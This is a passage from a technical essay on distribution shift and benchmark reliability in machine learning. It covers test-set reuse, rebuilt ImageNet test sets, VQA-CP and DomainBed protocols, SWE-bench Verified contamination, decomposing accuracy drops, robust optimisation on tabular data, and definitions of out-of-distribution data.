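This guarantee fails if later models depend on earlier scores, as Miller (2022) explains in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, and researchers may respond differently to each one. The kth model could therefore be any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) models, and the bound has to cover all of them. For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the formula gives an ε of about 68 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. In general, the possible error now grows like √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n).

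A team could deliberately raise its score on a fixed test set without making progress on the task. For example, it could submit 1,000 models that guess at random on a two-class test set of 10,000 examples. It could then reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000 on each example. The models would now average about 50.4% accuracy on the test set, and the vote would be right on about 60% of the examples. On new data the vote would still be right half the time, because the team has learned only about the labels in this test set.

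Overfitting a test set through reuse is harder when there are more classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) proves a tighter worst-case bound on this overfitting for problems with many classes. With 50,000 images, 1,000 classes and 1,000 scores, as might happen on ImageNet, the bound is about 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for two classes. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

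### Scores on rebuilt test sets

Honest researchers aren't trying to extract the labels, so the worst case may have little bearing on their results. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, examined ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after almost ten years of intense use. They built ImageNetV2 and a new CIFAR-10 test set by following the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

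If P is the distribution behind the old test set and Q the one behind the new set, the increase in a model's error is

[R(f; P) − old error] + [R(f; Q) − R(f; P)] + [new error − R(f; Q)].

The first bracket measures fitting to the old examples, the second measures distribution shift, and the third measures sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images. One model's scores can't separate the first two brackets, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old examples, their lead over earlier ones should have shrunk on the new images.

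Progress on the original ImageNet test set carried over to a new one. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% on the original test set to 44.0% on the new one, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's lead over AlexNet therefore grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. The order of the models hardly changed on either dataset.

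This is strong evidence that the improvements were real, but it doesn't rule out some fitting to the test set. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Harder images can also widen the gaps between good models, which might hide a small amount of fitting. After the probit transform, the best model's lead over AlexNet is about 6% smaller on the new images. Fitting could explain this, or the new images could vary more in difficulty.

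Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift they had tried to avoid. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, using crowd workers' judgements of whether each candidate photograph showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the version that best matched the original's rate of agreement. It was 3.2 points lower for a version limited to images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points higher for one made of the most widely accepted images. All three versions came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed incorrect images by hand. So even a well-documented collection procedure did not define P precisely enough to reproduce the scores.

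Other evidence suggests that fitting to test examples is rare. Miller rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of it after more than five years of heavy use, but all the models did much worse on text from other sources. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where the final ranking is computed only once, on a separate test set. Miller describes his findings as in line with theirs.

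Reusing a test set may cause little overfitting because models make similar mistakes. Miller examined 66 ImageNet models and found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Testing similar models gives fewer separate chances for a lucky score. Another possible reason is that researchers mostly respond to new records and ignore small differences below them, so they learn less from the test set than the worst case assumes. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

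### When methods fit the shift

The problem with VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images, was the shift itself. Its makers sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words, then randomly assigned each combination of question type and answer to training or testing. An answer that is common for a question type in training is therefore usually rare in testing. The split was meant to penalise models that answer from the question without using the image.

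*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identifies two problems besides the reliance on how the split was built. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so almost all teams used the OOD test set to choose their settings. They also measured ID accuracy only after retraining on VQA v2, where opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so their ID and OOD scores came from different models.

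The researchers exposed these practices with deliberately simple methods. They also held back 8,000 training examples to measure the same model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The table gives accuracy on yes/no questions.

| Method | OOD test set | Held-back training data | After retraining on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| Random answers, with rare training answers made common | 83.3% | 55.4% | 64.1% |
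| Ordinary model with its top answer discarded | 82.4% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary model with a strong random-image penalty | 83.9% | 64.2% | 76.5% |

The second method does not use the image at all, yet it beat every published method in the paper's comparison, the best of which scored 72.8%. The last method, which resembles published ones, pairs questions with the wrong images and penalises the model for giving the right answer anyway. This lowered the score on the held-back data by 15 points, but the usual check after retraining showed a loss of only about one point.

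The bound on best-of-k selection can't reveal this problem. The random method's 83.3% is a good estimate of its accuracy on Q₁, and a new test set built by the same rule would confirm it. But it doesn't follow that the method would also cope with another shift. The developers here knew almost everything that mattered about the target, and a threat model would have had to state what they were allowed to know.

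Some of the progress may still have been real. Guessing is almost never right on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. A weaker random-image penalty raised OOD accuracy on these questions from 44.0% to 46.0%, but lowered ID accuracy from 55.7% to 53.4%. The paper recommends analysing such questions separately.

### How DomainBed chose its settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the choice of settings part of the comparison in DomainBed. Two of its seven datasets contain coloured or rotated digits. The others are PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, which vary the style or source of images; Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from different locations; and DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches. For each test domain, they trained models on the remaining domains using ordinary training (ERM) and eight specialised methods, with 20 random choices of settings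 for each method. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

They then picked the best settings by three rules. The first uses held-back data from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar to them. The second holds out each training domain in turn, which assumes that all domains are draws from a common distribution. The third, called oracle selection, uses data from the test domain. They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to 20 evaluations per method.

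| Data used to choose settings | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best average of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method's average accuracy beat that of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by as much as one percentage point under any rule for choosing the methods' settings. On the coloured digits, which the invariant risk minimization (IRM) paper had used to demonstrate its method, IRM had a large advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings with data from the test domain. They conclude that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

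Their ERM models also beat the best published averages they listed for four datasets. On PACS, for example, the models scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. The researchers credit larger networks, stronger data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. Some earlier gains may therefore have come from comparisons with weak versions of ordinary training. They acknowledge that the specialised methods might improve with the same care. The datasets may also be misspecified.

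### Information in pretrained weights

DomainBed's networks for photographs and drawings started from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this leaks information about the test domains, several of which, like ImageNet, contain ordinary photographs.

To test this, they compared retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer, which relies more on the original weights. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave higher average accuracy (67.9% compared with 65.5%). On PACS, the two were almost equal when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but retraining the whole network was far better on sketches (77.1% compared with 45.9%). Relying more on the original weights mostly worked better when the test domain resembled ImageNet. When the original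 weights came from training on unlabelled images, retraining the whole network was better on Office-Home too.

These results suggest that many scores measure what a network learned from ImageNet more than what it learned from the benchmark's training domains. They don't prove this, because retraining a whole network can also damage useful features. A hospital that only wants an accurate model benefits from good pretrained weights wherever they come from, but those weights make it harder for researchers to credit the result to a method for handling shift.

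Yu, Zhang and colleagues reran ten methods starting from weights trained without labels, and tested each trained model on two domains at once where the dataset had enough domains. Fishr fell from third place to eighth with one network and sixth with another, while RSC rose from seventh to second with both. SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, came first every time. It beat ordinary training (ERM) by 3.3 points in the old ranking and by 3.3 and 2.0 in the new ones. DomainBed's 2020 result therefore doesn't rule out methods that beat ordinary training, and SWAD's lead across these tests is better evidence of progress than a high score under a single protocol would be.

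### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Test examples can also end up in the training data. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model sees the problem description and the code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

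The first of OpenAI's two reasons was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the task description. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, these rates don't apply to the full benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the best score was already 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement.

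The second reason was that models had seen some of the tasks before. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, and it recalled, roughly correctly, which software release had introduced that parameter.

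Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, but this similarity doesn't show that the rise came from memorised tasks. OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training, but its report doesn't give the share of tasks each model had seen or how much this raised the scores. The evidence is reason to distrust small differences between leading models, but not to dismiss all the progress since 2024.

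### Hidden, rotating and new tests

Some remedies limit what researchers can learn from each score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes giving access to the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, which typically adds random noise so that no single example has much influence on the result. In the worst case, this noise roughly squares the number of adaptive evaluations a test set can support. It limits overfitting to individual test examples, but it doesn't stop researchers from exploiting a known difference between the training and test distributions. On VQA-CP, discarding a model's top answer raised its score from 43% to 82%, a jump that a little noise would not have hidden.

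Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for them to enter the training data, and OpenAI now favours privately written tasks. But outsiders can't check hidden tests for mistakes, which are common even in public ones. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the company later audited the benchmark and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

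Regularly replacing the test set addresses both memorised tasks and fitting to the test examples. But average accuracy differed by about 14 points across the three versions of the new ImageNet test set, so scores from different test sets can't be compared directly. Organisers have to rerun the older models on each new set, as Recht and colleagues did. A more ambitious approach is to collect examples that the current models get wrong, retrain, and repeat. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

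To detect that a method has been fitted to one shift, researchers must test it on a different one. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* recommends benchmarks with several types and degrees of shift, and insists that researchers measure in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the same trained model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing each model on several domains, which makes it harder to tune a model to any one of them. In their experiments, choosing settings on a single test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points, and choosing them on three domains together reduced this gain by 35% to 79%.

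For the pneumonia model, organisers could publish the permitted ranges of age, illness rate and exposure in advance, but keep the test hospitals secret. Each team would submit one model with its settings fixed. The organisers would test it at newly recruited hospitals within those ranges, alongside the previous year's models. They would need many hospitals, since the effective sample size is the number of hospitals, and they would have to recruit new ones once the results were public.

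## Do formally defined shifts match the shifts that occur?

Publishing permitted ranges in advance is useful only if hospitals stay within them. An uncertainty set may leave out most real hospitals, or include distributions that no hospital has, such as the one that results from testing only healthy patients. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that few researchers have examined the patterns of real shifts, so it is unclear whether the assumptions behind robust algorithms hold in practice. To find out, they needed a way to identify which part of the distribution was responsible when a model performed worse in a new place.

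### Splitting a drop in accuracy

The method they used comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let R_P(x) be a model's average loss on cases with input x under P, and R_Q(x) its average loss on such cases under Q. One can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S over inputs, with density proportional to

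p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. S gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both places, and none to inputs that one place lacks. The increase in risk from P to Q is then the sum of three parts:

- E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)], the effect of moving from P's inputs to the shared ones
- E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)], the change in loss on the same inputs
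- E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to Q's

The first and third parts measure covariate shift, and the second measures a change in P(Y | X). In the following invented example, the only input is a patient's age group.

| Patients | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B | Share in S | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 60 | 80% | 40% | 66.7% | 3% | 6% |
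| Adults of 60 and over | 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 12% | 15% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 30% |

The model's error rate is 4.8% at A and 14.4% at B. With the age mix of S, it would be 6% using A's error rates by age and 9% using B's. Of the increase of 9.6 percentage points, 1.2 come from moving from A's age mix to that of S, 3.0 from moving from A's error rates by age to B's, and 5.4 from moving from the age mix of S to B's.

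The first 1.2 points arise because B has more older adults, and the model already made more errors on them at A. Giving such patients more weight in training may help. The next 3.0 points arise because the model errs more often at B than at A on adults of the same age. The developers may need new diagnoses from B or additional inputs to fix this. Most of the last 5.4 points come from children, whom A never treated, so the obvious remedy is to collect and label children's X-rays.

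With images or long records, p and q are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two places' inputs apart and turn its probabilities into weights. They need only enough labelled cases from Q to evaluate the model, which may be far fewer than they would need to train a new one. They acknowledge that the division between the two covariate parts is somewhat arbitrary.

The result also depends on which variables are treated as inputs. If a noisier scanner at B raised the error rate in both adult groups, the increase would fall under the second part in the example above. If the whole image were the input, the noise would instead be a change in P(X).

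### Shifts between states, cities and years

Liu and colleagues applied the method to tabular data, which has one row per person or event and one column per variable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that such data is common in credit scoring and medical diagnosis, but researchers had done little work on how shifts affect it.

Three of the five datasets come from US census surveys. Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has changed address, or has public health insurance. The other two tasks are to predict whether a taxi ride will last at least 30 minutes and whether a road accident is severe. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, testing 200 configurations of each on every pair of training and target data, for a total of more than 86,000 model configurations. They then split the drop in accuracy of the best XGBoost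 model, which combines many decision trees. The table gives their seven main examples. R² measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from accuracy on the training distribution, across all the methods and configurations.

| Task | Training data → target data | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
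| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the age mix of a sample from California. It is a covariate shift by design, and the method correctly attributed none of the drop to P(Y | X). The other six shifts are natural, and in five of them most of the drop came from P(Y | X).

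Across all the pairs, Liu and colleagues conclude that changes in P(Y | X) are the most prevalent kind, though their figures are not entirely consistent. The paper's introduction attributes 80% of 169 pairs with drops above 8 points primarily to P(Y | X). A later section attributes more than half of the drop to P(Y | X) in 87.2% of these pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. But 169 is also the total number of possible pairs in the six natural settings, and at least one of those had a drop of only 6.4 points, so the percentages probably describe fewer pairs. Also, 150 of the 169 pairs come from three census tasks with one training state each, so they are far from independent. The general finding is clear enough for these datasets, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

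Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause of concept shift. When they compared California with Puerto Rico, the link between inputs and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They guessed that language mattered and added English proficiency from the census database, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The populations had not changed, so the size of a concept shift depends partly on which variables researchers include.

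Images usually contain most of the information people use to label them, so Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in image data. They didn't test this, and none of their datasets is medical. Covariate shift may be a more reasonable assumption for the pneumonia model than it was for income, unless hospitals diagnose the same image differently.

The table also shows a limit to the accuracy-on-the-line finding. R² was at least 0.75 in the two pairs where covariate shift dominated and at most 0.51 in the other five. But R² did not fall steadily as the share due to P(Y | X) rose. It was much higher for the taxi rides than for the accidents, for example.

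### Why one model can't suit both places

Under covariate shift, the best prediction for each input is the same in both distributions, so a flexible enough model can in principle be the best one for both. A change in P(Y | X) can make this impossible. The lecture slides *Week 2* (2025) give the average rent of a one-bedroom home as $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model that receives only a description of the home must predict the same rent for identical homes in the two cities. The midpoint would be off by about $1,010 in each. More data won't help unless the model also receives the city as an input.

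The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. Suppose that, among people with identical census answers, 70% earn more than $50,000 in one state and 30% do in another. Predicting "yes" for them is wrong 30% of the time in the first state and 70% of the time in the second, and predicting "no" gives the reverse. A separate model for each state would have an error rate of 30%, but no single model can get below 50% in both states. This is a milder version of the label-flipping argument.

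Not every change in P(Y | X) creates such a conflict. If the shares were 90% and 60%, "yes" would be the best prediction in both states, although its error rate would rise from 10% to 40%. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two situations with a measure called relative regret:

(target error of the best model for P) / (target error of the best model for Q) − 1.

Suppose that, among examples with the same X, 90% have one of two labels in the source and 60% have it in the target. Predicting that label is the best choice in both, so accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, but no other model would do better on the target. If the shares are instead 70% and 30%, switching to the other label raises target accuracy from 30% to 70%, a relative gain of 133%. A drop due to P(Y | X) therefore doesn't by itself show that a better model for the target exists.

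Liu and colleagues found low relative regret on five comparisons built from popular tabular datasets, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. They infer that such benchmarks mostly contain covariate shift. If so, good results on them are weak evidence that a method works when the best prediction for the same inputs differs between training and test data.

### How DRO methods performed

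The 22 methods included five forms of DRO. Four of them protect against reweightings of the training data, and the fifth against changes in the shares of named groups. The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven settings (taxi rides, change of address, and the constructed shift in age) and did worse in the other four. Their results varied a lot with the configuration.

Liu and colleagues normally chose configurations using held-out data from the training distribution. When they used data from Puerto Rico instead, the DRO methods improved noticeably on the income task. This suggests that the default settings were poor for that shift, but also that the methods worked best with the kind of information they are supposed to do without. Tree-based methods such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy under the shift as other methods,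 probably because their advantage came from fitting the training distribution better.

All the DRO methods in this comparison used neural networks, so a loss to XGBoost could reflect the type of model more than the robust objective. Liu and colleagues examined this in *Rethinking distribution shifts*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*. The article is a revised version of their 2023 study, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation. It extended the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and the tuning affected performance more than the form of the uncertainty set or its radius.

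In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across prediction tasks. The methods were unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which resembles what DRO is designed to improve.

Namkoong explains that the worst-case distributions didn't resemble any real state. To check this, his group trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution that DRO had found within a KL-divergence set. On the health insurance task, accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but accuracy across the states fell a lot. A government that cared most about the worst-served state might accept that tradeoff, but most users would not. Li and colleagues likewise observe that real shifts often don't go in the worst-case direction, in which case DRO gives up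 performance to protect against a shift that doesn't happen.

Hu and colleagues' theorem on rankings had already made part of this result predictable for classification with f-divergence sets. The experiments also show that the commonly used sets describe differences between US states poorly, but they don't show that every set would.

### Lists of image corruptions

Computer vision researchers often specify shifts with a list of image corruptions. ImageNet-C, for example, contains ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar faults. Researchers commonly prepare models for such shifts with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to these synthetic changes carried over poorly to new photographs, and often even to other synthetic changes.

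Mintun and colleagues (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a way to measure how similar two image alterations are. They found that a model's performance on a corruption correlated strongly with how similar that corruption was to the alterations used in training. They then created new corruptions perceptually unlike those in ImageNet-C. Models trained with recent augmentation methods, which had improved scores on ImageNet-C, were significantly less robust to the new corruptions.

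*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant direction in research on corruption robustness and credits it with consistent improvements. Augmentation will keep raising scores as long as the test corruptions resemble the alterations used in training.

The same problem can affect any list of shifts that developers use for both training and testing. Suppose the pneumonia model has a 6% error rate on X-rays with listed faults and 30% on X-rays with unlisted ones. If a quarter of a hospital's X-rays have unlisted faults and the rest have listed ones, the overall error rate is 12%, twice the 6% measured in testing. The tests can't measure the error rate on unlisted faults or how often those faults occur. Holding out whole families of changes, as Gilmer and colleagues proposed, would give some idea of the error rate.

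### Fitting the set to past shifts

Defenders of formal definitions can accept these results and reply that the uncertainty sets were badly chosen, as Namkoong himself argues. He says researchers have picked these sets mainly for mathematical convenience and should base them on shifts they have observed. His group tried DRO methods that allow only selected variables to change, such as those that differ most between age groups. For the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, they focused on the link between income and insurance coverage, which had shifted the most. Performance varied a lot with the variables they selected. This confirms that the choice of set matters, but it doesn't show that a set fitted to one shift will work for another.

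For hospitals, the simplest version would be to record how much some quantity, such as scanner exposure, varied between earlier hospitals, and to permit that range. If the next hospital and n earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution of hospitals, the chance that its exposure lies between the lowest and highest earlier values is

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If developers set a quantity's range from the lowest and highest values at earlier hospitals, the chance that the next hospital falls within it is 80% with 9 earlier hospitals and 95% with 39. If they set ranges for three unrelated quantities, the chance that the next hospital falls within all three is about 86%, even with 39 earlier hospitals. Fitting the set of shifts to past shifts therefore assumes that future hospitals are like the sampled ones, as does generalising from a benchmark's test hospitals.

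Domain knowledge can replace some of this data. For example, a radiographer may know which exposures are physically sensible. But knowledge about one target may not help with another. Adding English proficiency improved every method that Liu and colleagues tested on Puerto Rico, but made no significant difference when models trained on data from California were applied to South Dakota.

### Checking after deployment

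The third reply is that developers can check their assumptions once the model is in use and fix whatever failed. Cai and colleagues give the example of an employment model trained in West Virginia that was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. In slides, Namkoong attributes the drop to a change in P(Y | X) caused by a missing variable, education. Adding education to the inputs might fix this, but collecting more West Virginia records with the same variables would not.

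The diagnosis can also make data collection more efficient. In the Puerto Rico study, Liu and colleagues trained one model for each place, found the people for whom the models' predictions differed most, and described that group with a small decision tree. Adding labelled data on 250 people from the group to the training set improved accuracy more than adding data on 250 people chosen at random from Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues present this result as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

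When several steps of the data-generating process change at once, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide the resulting change in performance among them. Each step's share is the average effect of changing it, taken over all the orders in which the changes could have been made. In the earlier threat model for the pneumonia classifier, the miss rate was 6.4% at hospital A, 7.8% if only the age mix changed, 9.6% if only the exposure changed, and 12.2% if both did. The age mix adds 1.4 points if it changes first and 2.6 if it changes second, so its share is 2.0 points. The exposure adds 3.2 or 4.4, so its share is 3.8. The two shares add up to the full increase of 5.8 points.

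These methods have practical limits. The *Week 2* slides acknowledge that the shared distribution is hard to interpret when there are many inputs, and that separating P(X) from P(Y | X) is "a bare minimum" because users need more specific advice. Attribution also requires data from the target. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that researchers often have no data from after deployment, and that many things can cause new shifts, including marketing campaigns, natural disasters and entry into new markets. Hospital B could not split up the error rate until it had confirmed diagnoses, and by then the model would already have misdiagnosed some patients.

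## What counts as a shift when the training data is most of the web?

Splitting up an error rate requires data from the training distribution P, which hospital A has in its own records. Suppose the hospital replaces its pneumonia model with a general-purpose model that a technology company trained on much of the web. The company keeps its training data private, so the hospital can't calculate importance weights, measure the distance from P to Q, work out which mechanism changed, or use Shi and colleagues' corrected measure of effective robustness.

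Releasing the data would solve only part of the problem. A distribution that covers most of the web gives some probability to almost everything, so the support condition nearly always holds. But if one training image in 100,000 is a chest X-ray, and the target is a radiology department, importance weighting gives each of those X-rays a weight of about 100,000. The department can infer very little about the model's error rate from the fact that X-rays are "in-distribution".

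Many researchers have created out-of-distribution (OOD) data by choosing categories that don't occur in training. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rejects this approach for vision-language models, which take images and text together. These models have no fixed list of categories, and outsiders can't check that a category never appeared in training. Showing that something did appear is easier. OpenAI found that models could reproduce the fixes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which showed that they had seen those tasks, but a model that can't reproduce a task may still have seen it.

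There is also usually more than one P, because developers train large models in stages, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. Pretraining uses a huge general corpus, the next stage uses instructions with example responses, and a later one may use people's preferences between responses. They call an input x OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for instance if its probability density pₖ(x) is below a threshold τₖ. A coding request in an unusual format might be ordinary for pretraining but OOD for the instruction stage. The model would then have the knowledge it needs but fail to follow the instruction, which calls for a different remedy than missing knowledge does. The definition is clear enough, but applying it requires a representative sample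 from each stage.

### Definitions relative to the model

Some researchers define a shift by its effect on a model instead. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use the rise in risk,

ΔR(f) = R(f; Q) − R(f; P),

and treat a large rise as a sign of a substantial shift. (They also mention a divergence between the distributions as an alternative.) This definition still refers to P, but a developer can estimate R(f; P) from a reference test set without seeing the rest of the training data.

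Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, dispense with P altogether. If Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x, the scope of a model f is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

Guérin and colleagues study runtime monitors, components that try to reject a model's unsafe predictions while it is in use. Many researchers judge a monitor by whether it can tell out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones. Guérin and colleagues think they should judge it by whether it catches the model's errors. They call the inputs that the model gets wrong "out of the model's scope".

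One reason Guérin and colleagues give is that the boundary of the distribution is arbitrary. They brightened photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they become OOD. One could call a set of images OOD for a model when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. The first brightened set would then be ID with a threshold of 75% but OOD with one of 85%. As they acknowledge, whether a set is OOD then depends on the model, and the definition applies to sets of images, not to single ones.

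They also simulated a detector that separates ID and OOD images perfectly, using 27 OOD datasets and two types of network. When the OOD images showed classes the network had never learned, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests. The errors it missed were on ID images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

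A monitor has no correct answers to check against when a model is in use, so it relies on indirect signs, such as the model's uncertainty or the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither sign shows whether an input comes from another distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and a standard distance-based detector did barely better than guessing at detecting the dogs. A model can also be uncertain about an ambiguous image from the training distribution, even though nothing has shifted.

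### If a shift is whatever lowers the score

Performance-based definitions of shift are a problem for judging whether a model is robust. Suppose hospital B counts as a shift for model f if f's error rate there is more than 5 percentage points higher than at hospital A, and f is robust to a shift if the rise is 5 points or less. Then no model can be robust to any shift, because a change that raises a model's error rate by 5 points or less doesn't count as a shift. Saying that f failed at B because the distribution shifted would also explain nothing, since the failure is the only reason B counts as a shift.

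The definition also makes it hard to compare models. If one model's error rate rises from 5% to 15% at hospital B and another's rises from 5% to 6%, B is a shift for the first model only. An average over each model's own shifts would leave out the second model's success at B.

A change can also be harmful without raising the overall error rate. In an earlier example, a model misdiagnosed 2% of patients under 60 and 12% of older ones, for an overall error rate of 4% at hospital A. Suppose hospital C treats only patients under 60 and has a poor scanner that doubles their error rate to 4%. The model's risk is the same at C as at A, so by this definition nothing has shifted, even though the scanner causes half of C's errors. Conversely, a model may do worse at a hospital only because its patients are harder to diagnose, and this definition would count that as a shift.

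The circular definition is harmless unless someone uses it to make a claim about robustness. Guérin and colleagues want to catch errors, and their definition of scope identifies them directly. Jeon and colleagues use the definition to set up a question about a second model. They train small "weak" models on one distribution, then use those models' predictions as labels to train a larger "strong" model on another. The rise in risk measures how unfamiliar the second distribution is to the weak models. With the simplest training method, the strong model was less accurate than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption. That result doesn't follow from the definition, because the strong model could have overcome the weak one's mistakes.

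A partial solution is to use one group of models to find difficult data, fix the test set, and then test models that had no part in choosing it. A new model can pass or fail such a test. But the test set is difficult relative to the first group of models, and showing that it comes from a different distribution requires more evidence.

### The evidence in OODBench

To build their test data, Lin and colleagues took photographs from two general collections and two sets of driving scenes, and paired each with the name of an object in it. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each name matched its image. They flagged a pair as OOD if either model scored it below a threshold or scored the name of some other object higher, and they checked samples by hand. The final set has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, with about 18,000 on "hard" pairs that both models flagged and 22,000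 on "simple" pairs that only one flagged.

The flagged objects are supposed to be incidental to the scene, such as a small object in the background of a street, or unusual in form. Lin and colleagues reason that captions mostly describe the main subject of a picture, so a model learns less about everything else. On this view, shift depends on how well the model learned a category rather than whether the category appeared in training.

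They then try to show that the data really is OOD. For models whose training data is open, they apply the same selection rules to a training collection, and for each model m they calculate

r_m = (pairs with a match in the model's training data) / (all pairs).

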